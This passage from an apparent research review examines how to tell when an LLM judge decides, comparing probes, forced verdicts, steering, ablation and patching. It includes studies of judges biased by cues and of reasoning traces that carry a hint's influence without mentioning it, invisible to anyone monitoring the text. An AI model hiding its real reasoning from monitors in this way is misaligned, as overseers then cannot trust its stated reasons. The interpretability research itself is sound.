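The forecast can still swing widely on a single trace, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the swing. Its average over all traces stays flat, but the averages for traces that end in A and traces that end in B move apart. In the example, the average goes from 0.7 to 0.81 for the 210 traces that end in A, and from 0.7 to 0.43 for the 90 that end in B. A plot of these two averages can easily look like a judge making up its mind, even though the forecaster is only receiving information about the outcome.

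The present lean follows no such rule, because reasoning can change it in a predictable direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that

lean now − forecast now = −(expected total change in the lean from now to the end)

In the 100 comparisons, the left side is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so the lean towards A will rise by 0.35 on average. The forecast already includes this rise, so its expected change is zero. A flat readout near 0.9 is therefore compatible with reasoning that changes many verdicts.

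The martingale rule requires the forecast to be the true probability given all the information so far, and no earlier information may be dropped. The outcome and the way the judge continues, including its sampling settings and token limit, must also stay fixed. The formula for the lean also requires that the trace ends and that a verdict forced at the very end matches the final verdict. If the judge doesn't sample at random, the exact forecast given full information would be 0 or 1 from the start. A forecast that uses less information can fall in between, and it still follows the rule if no information is dropped along the way.

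### Why a fitted probe may break the rule

A probe that reads one activation at a time can lose information that was available at an earlier step. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a clue agrees with the outcome 80% of the time. The clue is visible to the probe at the first step but not at the second, and the third step reveals the outcome. When the clue points to A, a perfectly calibrated probe gives A a probability of 0.8 and then 0.5, a drop that is predictable from the first readout. The judge may still have access to the clue, since it can attend to the earlier token.

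A probe's errors can also make its readouts change predictably. If every readout is within 0.05 of the true forecast, errors can add a predictable change of up to 0.10 between two steps. Neither a high AUROC nor a low average calibration error guarantees that every readout is this accurate, and a shift in the average activation can make the errors larger.

Zhou and colleagues tested real probes on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. One probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and another whether the forced answer was correct. They then trained a small neural network to predict each probe's next change from the current activation and its position in the trace. If a probe forecast the final answer exactly, the network would have nothing to predict.

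The network predicted changes in both probes better than always predicting "no change", which scores 0. For the final-answer probe, it scored 0.249 in the smaller model and 0.244 in the larger. For the forced-answer probe, whose changes need not be unpredictable, the scores were 0.284 and 0.221. When the researchers refitted everything ten times on resampled problems, the forced-answer probe had the more predictable changes in four runs for the smaller model and one for the larger.

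The researchers call this test unresolved because they can't tell whether the probes lose earlier information or are inaccurate. The final-answer probes had AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.735, just below the 0.75 minimum they had set in advance. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies to exact forecasts. But a fitted probe may not behave like an exact forecast, so a predictable trend in its readouts could come from the probe itself.

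### A misleading hint

The paper's clearest evidence that forecast and lean can differ comes from an experiment without probes. At 90 points where the 1.5B model would have answered correctly if stopped, the researchers inserted a one-sentence hint that claimed an earlier error and named a wrong answer as correct. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the correct answer only 32.2% of the time and the hinted wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of runs, compared with 94.4% without the hint.

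An accurate forecast of the final answer would hardly have changed, even though the forced answer changed in most cases. But the forced answer may mostly repeat the last number the model has read. After a similar sentence that claimed an error without naming another answer, 91.7% of forced answers were still correct. So a forced verdict is also an imperfect measure of what a model has concluded, especially just after the trace names a candidate.

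The forcing text also matters. When the researchers cut 160 traces short and ended the reasoning without asking for an answer, 69% of the continuations gave no answer within the 220-token limit. The model mostly kept reasoning. When it did answer, its answer and the forced answer were either both correct or both incorrect in 85.7% of cases.

Without a hint, further reasoning rarely led the models away from a correct answer on these mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer available and ran four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the correct answer. The test starts from correct answers, so it doesn't show how often reasoning replaces wrong ones.

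Plots by token count can also mislead because short traces drop out. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Answers in the traces that were still running improved by 8.5 points, but the traces that had finished were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. A judge's average readout could fall in the same way without its verdict changing in any trace, so researchers should follow the same traces throughout.

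### Repeating the trace, or anticipating it

Once the judge has written "the first answer is therefore right", a decoder can predict the verdict by detecting that sentence. Forced verdicts don't solve this problem. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a completed chain of reasoning tend to take the answer from its text instead of going through the steps again. The obvious check is to use only activations from before the verdict appears in the trace.

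It is hard to tell from an early readout whether the model has decided, because an activation also contains information about the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic puzzles with several possible answers. They located the first point where a trace was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the final answer. They then trained two probes on the activation just before that name, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

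| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes could easily read what the model was about to write but could barely read its final answer, if at all. Closer to the conclusion, the final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. Qwen3.5-4B's probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, its accuracy had fallen to 38.9%.

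This confusion is particularly likely with pairwise judges, because they name both answers repeatedly. As a judge writes "Answer A is clearer, but answer B is more complete", a probe could favour A just before the judge names A and B just before it names B, even if the judge's preference never changes. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe to predict which answer the judge will mention next, and by reading activations far from any mention of either answer.

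Anticipation doesn't explain every early readout. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on exam questions, using attention probes that read the whole trace so far. One probe predicted the final answer, and another predicted the next option letter mentioned. At layer 22, the final-answer probe was 63 percentage points better than always guessing the most common letter, and the next-letter probe was 23 points better. Even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe was 40 points better than guessing.

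When the model's final answer was wrong, the probe gave that wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was predicting the model's choice and not just identifying the correct option. The probe could still be forecasting where the reasoning would lead, and Han and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence of when the model decided. They also can't explain why the two experiments differ, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed between them.

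A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B came closer to pairwise judging. The model received 500 questions with two possible answers each, analysed both answers and stated whether the first was correct. Linear probes were trained to identify the correct answer from the activations at single tokens. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. Over the last 100, the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about 40 tokens remained, and it reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten.

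The probes succeeded earlier with another prompt, which told the model to choose an answer before estimating its confidence, probably because the model had already written its choice. The late rise under the first prompt is consistent with a late decision, but single-token probes have previously missed answers in the middle of a trace, and the experiment included no forced verdicts.

### An answer that becomes stable only near the end

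Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compares what probes can read with what a model answers when interrupted. The model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, is not acting as a judge but adding numbers of up to six digits. Addition is convenient because the intermediate values are known exactly. For each column, Dalton trained linear probes to predict the carry coming in, the carry going out and the digit of the result. The ranges below cover two versions of the model, one from an early stage of its training and one from a late stage, with results averaged over the layers.

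| Value | End of prompt | Two thirds through the reasoning | At the answer | Always guessing the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | 71–74% | 57–61% | 63–67% | 57% |
| Outgoing carry | 72–73% | 57–58% | 72–75% | 55% |
| Result digit | 23% | 19–21% | not reported | 25% |

Dalton then cut the reasoning at natural boundaries, such as the end of a sentence or calculation, and asked for an immediate answer. The test used 231 traces from 77 problems with four or six digits. A trace counts as committed from the first boundary after which every forced answer is correct. Halfway through the reasoning, between 0% and 18.8% of traces were committed, depending on the length of the numbers, the version that wrote the trace and the version that continued it. At 80% of the reasoning, the range was still only 0% to 44.4%.

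In a section titled "Decodability Is Not Commitment", Dalton argues that information can be available to a probe before the model has settled on its answer. The conclusion is sound, but the probe results only partly support it. Probes could read the carries at the end of the prompt, but were barely better than guessing two thirds of the way through the reasoning. Probes for the result digits never beat guessing, so no probe read the answer itself. The results show that intermediate values can be readable without a stable answer.

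In a separate test on 100 easier problems, two versions of the model were right 98% and 99% of the time without any reasoning. When Dalton cut the reasoning two thirds of the way through and forced an answer, they were right only 17% to 22% of the time. After the complete reasoning, they were right 89% to 96% of the time. Dalton suggests that the interruption leaves the model with a partial result, which it tends to give as its answer. This seems more likely than the model knowing the answer, losing it and then finding it again.

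The definition of commitment also makes the measured time later, because a single wrong forced answer resets it. If each interruption had a 5% chance of causing an error by itself, a trace with 20 boundaries left would get through them all without such an error only 36% of the time. A less strict rule would count an answer as stable after several correct results in a row. Reporting both measures would show how much the timing depends on the rule.

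### Where early decoding does suggest an early decision

Researchers who interpret early decoding as early decision can reply that there is sometimes evidence besides the probe. DeepSeek-R1's forced answers supported the probe on easy exam questions, and Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues changed some of the models' choices by steering.

The reply works well for the easy exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 could usually give its final answer immediately, and its reasoning seldom changed it, so these cases meet both parts of the definition. A text-only baseline might do as well as the probe there, but this no longer matters much, because the forced answers are direct evidence. The reply works less well for Cox and colleagues' questions about anachronisms, where the models had an answer ready but often changed it after the researchers inserted mistaken reasoning. Those answers would probably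 have survived the model's own reasoning, but new text could still change them.

A model can also be very uncertain when it is forced to answer early, even if that answer matches its final one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), language models answered forecasting questions with and without reasoning. The forced answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions, so a decoder that read out the forced answer early would have missed the eventual choice on the other third. Before reasoning, the models often spread their probability over several candidates, and for about two thirds of questions the reasoning mainly concentrated it on the leading one. A candidate can start with a probability of 0.4 and lead throughout, but it would be misleading to say that the model had already decided on it at 0.4.

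Sometimes the model's output also points to one answer before a probe does. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studied models that reason in vectors on yes-or-no questions. Their output probabilities strongly favoured one answer from early on, while probes still showed support for both answers until the last step. Judging by the output alone would therefore date the decision earlier than judging by the probes alone.

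The reply fails where forced answers change a lot during the reasoning, as they did in Dalton's additions and, for DeepSeek-R1, on hard science questions. The limited evidence on judges is mixed at best. In the project on invented criminal cases, the judge's lean sometimes changed sign partway through the reasoning. Villuri and colleagues found position bias in forced verdicts, so a probe and a forced verdict could agree only because both reflect the order of the answers.

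The evidence that a judge had decided early would be strong if its forced verdict picked the same answer in both orders and kept matching the final verdict at later cuts. The decoder would add evidence of its own only if it also beat a classifier that reads the text so far. In the train example, the forced verdict would have to pick 2 hours 25 minutes before the judge subtracts the times, whether that answer is labelled A or B, and still pick it after each sentence of the calculation.

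## Does the model act on what the decoder reads?

A decoder can predict a judge model's verdict perfectly from an activation the judge never uses. The claim that changing an activation changes the verdict is stronger than the claim that a decoder can recover the verdict from it. The claim that the judge used the activation to reach a particular verdict is stronger still.

In an invented example, an activation has three numbers. The judge adds the first number to four times the third, and answers A if the result is positive. In ordinary runs the second number is always a copy of the first, and the third is always zero. For one comparison the activation is (−2, −2, 0), so the judge answers B.

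| Edit | Activation | Judge's sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −2, 0) | −2 | B |
| Add 4 to the second number | (−2, 2, 0) | −2 | B |
| Add (0, 1, 1) | (−2, −1, 1) | 2 | A |
| Add 4 to the first number | (2, −2, 0) | 2 | A |

A decoder that reads the second number is always right, but changing that number has no effect on the judge's answer. A decoder with the direction (0, 1, 1) is also always right, and adding this direction to the activations changes the answer from B to A. But the judge answered B because of the first number, which this edit leaves unchanged. The edit worked only because it gave the third number a value that it never has in ordinary runs.

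Researchers have to edit an activation to show that it can change the verdict. To show that the judge used it, they also need evidence that its ordinary value made the difference in that run. Mehrafarin and Konstas found cases where an activation could change the answer but the model hadn't used it to reach that answer in the original run. When they copied an activation from a worked solution into a direct-answer run, it could produce the right answer even if the worked solution had ended in a wrong one.

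### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a direction to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers estimate v on training questions and choose a layer, a token and a strength α. When the model reaches that layer and token, they replace h with h′ and let the model continue as usual. They then compare the verdict with the one from an unedited run.

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations can damage the model and change its verdicts, so researchers also steer with random vectors of the same length. This is a weak control because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector's cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/64, so steering with it barely changes the activations along the directions the judge uses. Vectors that represent something else in the same judge, such as the topic, are a stricter control.

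The effect should also grow with α and reverse when α changes sign. If v points towards A, adding it should change B verdicts to A but not A verdicts to B, whereas damage would change verdicts in both directions. The judge should still write normally. When Cox and colleagues steered models along a direction that predicted their answers, increasing the strength made more outputs unreadable, which ended most of their tests early.

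Ablation removes a component instead of adding one. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average of u · h over many ordinary cases, then

h′ = h − (u · h)u + mu

This gives every case the same value along u, so the judge can no longer use that component to tell cases apart. If the verdicts change, the judge may have needed it. But ablation can mislead in the same way steering can. In the three-number example, with m at zero, removing the component along (0, 1, 1) moves the third number from 0 to 1 and turns B into A.

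Ablation can also miss a component that the judge does use, if the same information is available elsewhere. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) examined what happens when one field in a prompt changes after the model has processed the prompt. The stored states of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks, still carried the conclusion that followed from the old value. Replacing a few of these states only partly updated the decision, and a nearly complete update required replacing many. For the same reason, an experiment that edits one token of a judge's reasoning could easily find no effect.

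Patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual version, which uses a clean run where the model answers correctly and a corrupted run where a changed input makes it fail. Researchers save the clean run's activations, copy one into the corrupted run at the same layer and token, and check whether the model now answers correctly.

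The copied values occurred in a real run, which is an advantage over steering, but they may fit badly with the surrounding activations. Two reasoning traces also rarely match word for word, so the fortieth token in one may have no counterpart in the other. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) dealt with this by constructing aligned prompts for its experiments on small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

Patching needs controls too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tested randomly generated activations and activations from other questions on 32 mathematics problems. Activations from other questions also moved the model's output towards the one it gives when it reasons, but less than activations from the same question did, so part of the benefit was not specific to the problem. For a judge, researchers could patch in activations from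 an unrelated comparison with the same verdict, which should not change the verdict.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used problems with open-ended numerical answers because a patched model is unlikely to hit the right number by luck. A lucky match is much more likely when the model is a judge with only two possible verdicts.

### Steering a judge towards unfair scores

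The most detailed steering experiment on judges concerns bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and asked seven judges to score answers from 1 to 10. They added seven kinds of cue to the answers: the claimed source, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. In the main setup, the judges scored the answers without reasoning first.

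Unfavourable cues lowered the average score for all seven judges, while favourable cues had much less effect. A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 5.84 to 4.28. A note that 92% found it helpful also lowered the score, to 5.38. Lowering an answer's score because reviewers liked it is hard to defend, even if it is debatable whether a judge should always ignore other reviewers.

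The researchers examined the activations of three of the judges and did most of their steering on Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, with and without the cue, and took the difference. To estimate a bias direction, they kept only the pairs where the score had moved past a two-point threshold. Three of their estimates were the mean of the differences, their geometric median (which outliers affect less) and the direction in which they vary most. Three others came from linear classifiers that separate ordinary activations from strongly biased ones. Within each group of three, the directions were nearly the same, with cosines of at least 0.91. Between the groups the cosines were only 0.55 to 0.65, so the two groups of estimates match only roughly.

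For each cue, Xu and colleagues searched for the strength that shifted the scores most while at least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of the answers was preserved at least as well as under the written cue. The table shows how many points the scores moved on average for answers with no cue.

| Unfavourable cue | The cue itself, as text | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions |
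|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinions | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The abstract describes the effect of random directions as an order of magnitude smaller than that of a cue's own direction. Across the six cues with figures, the difference was clear, but the ratio was about 6 to 11 and exceeded ten only for reviewers' opinions. The directions of other cues had roughly 40% to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction, which suggests that part of each direction lowers scores in general and part is specific to the cue.

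Steering also worked in reverse. For three cues, subtracting the direction from biased runs removed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer neutrally, without telling it which cue was present, removed 9% to 15% of it.

This is good evidence that the directions can change scores, but weaker evidence that the written cues normally work through them. The strongest edits moved the scores about twice as far as the cues did, and several were at the last layer, where the model does little more than convert the activation into a score. An edit at layer 15 of 32 is more informative. With a much smaller push, it moved the scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66 points from the written note about reviewers, and every output was still valid. However, the detailed figures for random directions cover only the strongest setting for each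 cue.

Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to control the scores, and say that tracing the judge's natural pathway would take other experiments. In one such experiment, researchers would run the judge on the same answer with and without the cue, then repeat the run with the cue while resetting only the component along the bias direction to its value in the run without it. If the score recovered, that component probably carried the cue's effect in this case. Researchers could also erase the direction entirely, which Xu and colleagues mention as an alternative but didn't try.

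A logistic classifier using only the projections onto these directions at each layer could also predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Its AUROC was 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three held out of training. A more flexible classifier with many more features did better during development (0.93) but worse on the unseen benchmarks (0.75). A language model given the text scored about 0.63, but it had not been trained on these outcomes. A trained text classifier might come much closer by recognising the type of cue, since notes about reviewers lower scores far more than a change of tone does.

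### An internal verdict can be clear and wrong

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, applied patching and a linear readout to the same verdicts. They showed three vision-language models an image with a question and asked whether the combination was safe. The models judged without a reasoning trace, answering "Yes" or "No" immediately. The dataset has 57 pairs of cases that differ in one word of the question and 60 that differ in the image. In one pair, the image shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the question is either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?"

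The researchers copied activations between the two runs of a pair, in both directions, and measured how far the verdict moved:

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

Each P is the probability of the answer "safe". If P is 0.9 in the safe run and 0.1 in the unsafe run, a patch that raises the unsafe run's P to 0.5 gives a recovery of 0.5. They also tried partial patches, which mixed the two activations in four proportions, and stronger mixtures generally had larger effects.

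Patching the changed word or the changed part of the image worked in the early layers. In later layers this stopped working, and patching the last token of the prompt worked instead. At that token, a direction averaged over the other pairs worked nearly as well as the activation from the matching run, so the models seem to represent the verdict similarly across cases.

The researchers read out the verdict by projecting the last token's activation onto this average direction, which they estimated without the pair being tested. They computed the direction from the correct labels, but it predicted the models' own verdicts better than it predicted those labels. The figures below are for the image pairs.

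| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| First layer where the readout's AUROC exceeds 0.9 | 40 | 18 | 20 |
| First layer where patching recovers more than half | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| AUROC for the model's own verdict, at the patching layer | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.995 |
| AUROC for the correct label, at the last layer | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

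When a model wrongly judged a scene safe, the readout also tended to indicate "safe". A confident readout therefore predicts the model's answer but isn't independent evidence that the answer is right. The experiment didn't test whether a correct assessment exists elsewhere in the model.

In Gemma, the decoder could read the verdict from a token six layers before patching that token had much effect. The early signal may have no influence yet, but a patch can also fail because later layers collect the original evidence from earlier tokens, as in Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments.

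The interventions included only image pairs where the model got both cases right, which left 15 to 25 of the 60, depending on the model. So they provide no causal evidence about wrong verdicts. The researchers compared their readout with random directions but report no such comparison for steering.

### Changing one step of the reasoning

Neither study can show whether the information a decoder reads partway through a judge's reasoning affects the verdict, because their judges didn't reason. To test this, researchers could take a fixed decoder and a set of saved traces, and run the judge up to step t in each trace. They would edit the activation along the decoder's direction at that step only, then let the judge finish reasoning and give its verdict. Repeating this without the edit, with random directions, and at several strengths and steps would show where changing the activation can still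 change the verdict. If the judge samples its words at random, each condition needs many continuations, because two unedited runs can also end in different verdicts.

Removing the edit before the model answers is essential because it rules out a direct push on the answer. That possibility complicates the steering results of Cox and colleagues and of Esakkiraja and colleagues. Cox and colleagues found answers that didn't follow from the stated reasons, and argue that this suggests the steering bypassed the text. They accept that a direct push could also explain these answers, and they leave stopping the steering before the answer to future work.

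In the closest experiment on a reasoning judge, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues made a verifier of mathematics solutions stricter by steering it at every blank line. They changed many steps at once, and the verifier's text could change too.

An edit can also change the reasoning without changing the outcome. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) describes a problem that a model solved in 17 steps. When the researchers paused the model partway and edited a few attention heads to discourage detours, it finished in 12 steps. When the edit encouraged detours, it took 45 steps. The final answer was correct every time. This is a single example and the model wasn't a judge, but it shows why researchers have to measure the final verdict and not just the change in the text.

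### Through the activations or through the words

If an edit at step t changes a judge's final verdict, it could have done so in two ways. Later tokens can attend to what the model computed at step t, so the edit may affect them directly. The edit may also make the judge write a different sentence, such as "B contains an error", which the judge then reads like any other text. Anyone monitoring the trace could see the influence of that sentence, but not influence that passes only through the activations.

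Researchers can separate the edit's direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the words the judge writes by holding the text fixed. In one run, they edit the activations but give the judge the original words instead of its own. In another, they leave the activations alone and give the judge the words from the edited run. The table shows invented probabilities that the judge chooses A.

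| | Original text | Text from the edited run |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Edit at step t | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The edit raises the probability by 0.40 in total. With the original text, the edit adds 0.10, which must come through the activations. The new text adds 0.25 without the edit. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the edit and the new text occur together.

The fixed text has to stop before the judge states its conclusion, or the verdict will just repeat it and hide any influence through the activations. Fixed text can also create an odd mismatch, where the activations favour B while the words argue for A. But it removes the noise of random sampling, which is why *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* forces its models along a fixed answer when it measures how a change at one step of their wordless reasoning affects later steps.

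*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) made this kind of separation for prompt hints in question-answering models. In one condition, the prompt included a hint that a professor favoured a particular answer. The researchers selected reasoning traces that never mentioned the hint. They measured the hint's direct effect by adding it to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure its effect through the text, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it.

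With the professor's hint, the reasoning text raised the probability of the hinted answer in every smaller model and task, even though it never mentioned the hint. The hint's direct effect was larger than the text's for Gemma-3-4B on two sets of science questions, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on two of the tasks. When the prompt's metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect usually outweighed the text's, and Qwen3-32B wrote reasoning that made the hinted answer less likely. A judge's reasoning trace could similarly carry the influence of a biased cue without mentioning it. But a hint stays in the prompt for the whole run, so these results don't show what a brief change to one activation would do.

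There is also evidence that models can use information in stored activations that the corresponding words don't contain. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains a model to summarise each block of its reasoning, after which later tokens can no longer attend to the block itself. When the researchers kept the summaries word for word but recomputed their activations without access to the blocks, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The original activations had evidently kept some of the missing reasoning. An ordinary judge can attend to all its earlier text, so the prompt and the text so far determine all its activations. The *MEMENTO* model was also trained to work with hidden blocks, so it may depend on its stored activations more than a judge would.

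*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) comes closest to following an activation edit with the text held fixed. It studies which number a model picks when several are acceptable. The researchers made one edit before the answer, removed it, and fixed the first digit as 1, which left a choice between 15 and 17. The edit changed the model's preference from 17 to 15. They then swapped parts of the stored states between the edited and unedited runs.

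Copying the edited states of two layers into the unedited run reduced the log-probability lead of 17 over 15 from 0.39 to 0.10, but the answer was still 17. In the other direction, copying any of three partial sets of unedited states into the edited run restored 17. None of these sets could produce 15 by itself when its edited states were copied into the unedited run. A researcher who tested only whether unedited states restore the original answer would have concluded that each set controlled the choice. Judges may behave similarly when they already favour one verdict, so researchers should patch in both directions and report the change in probability alongside the number of changed verdicts.
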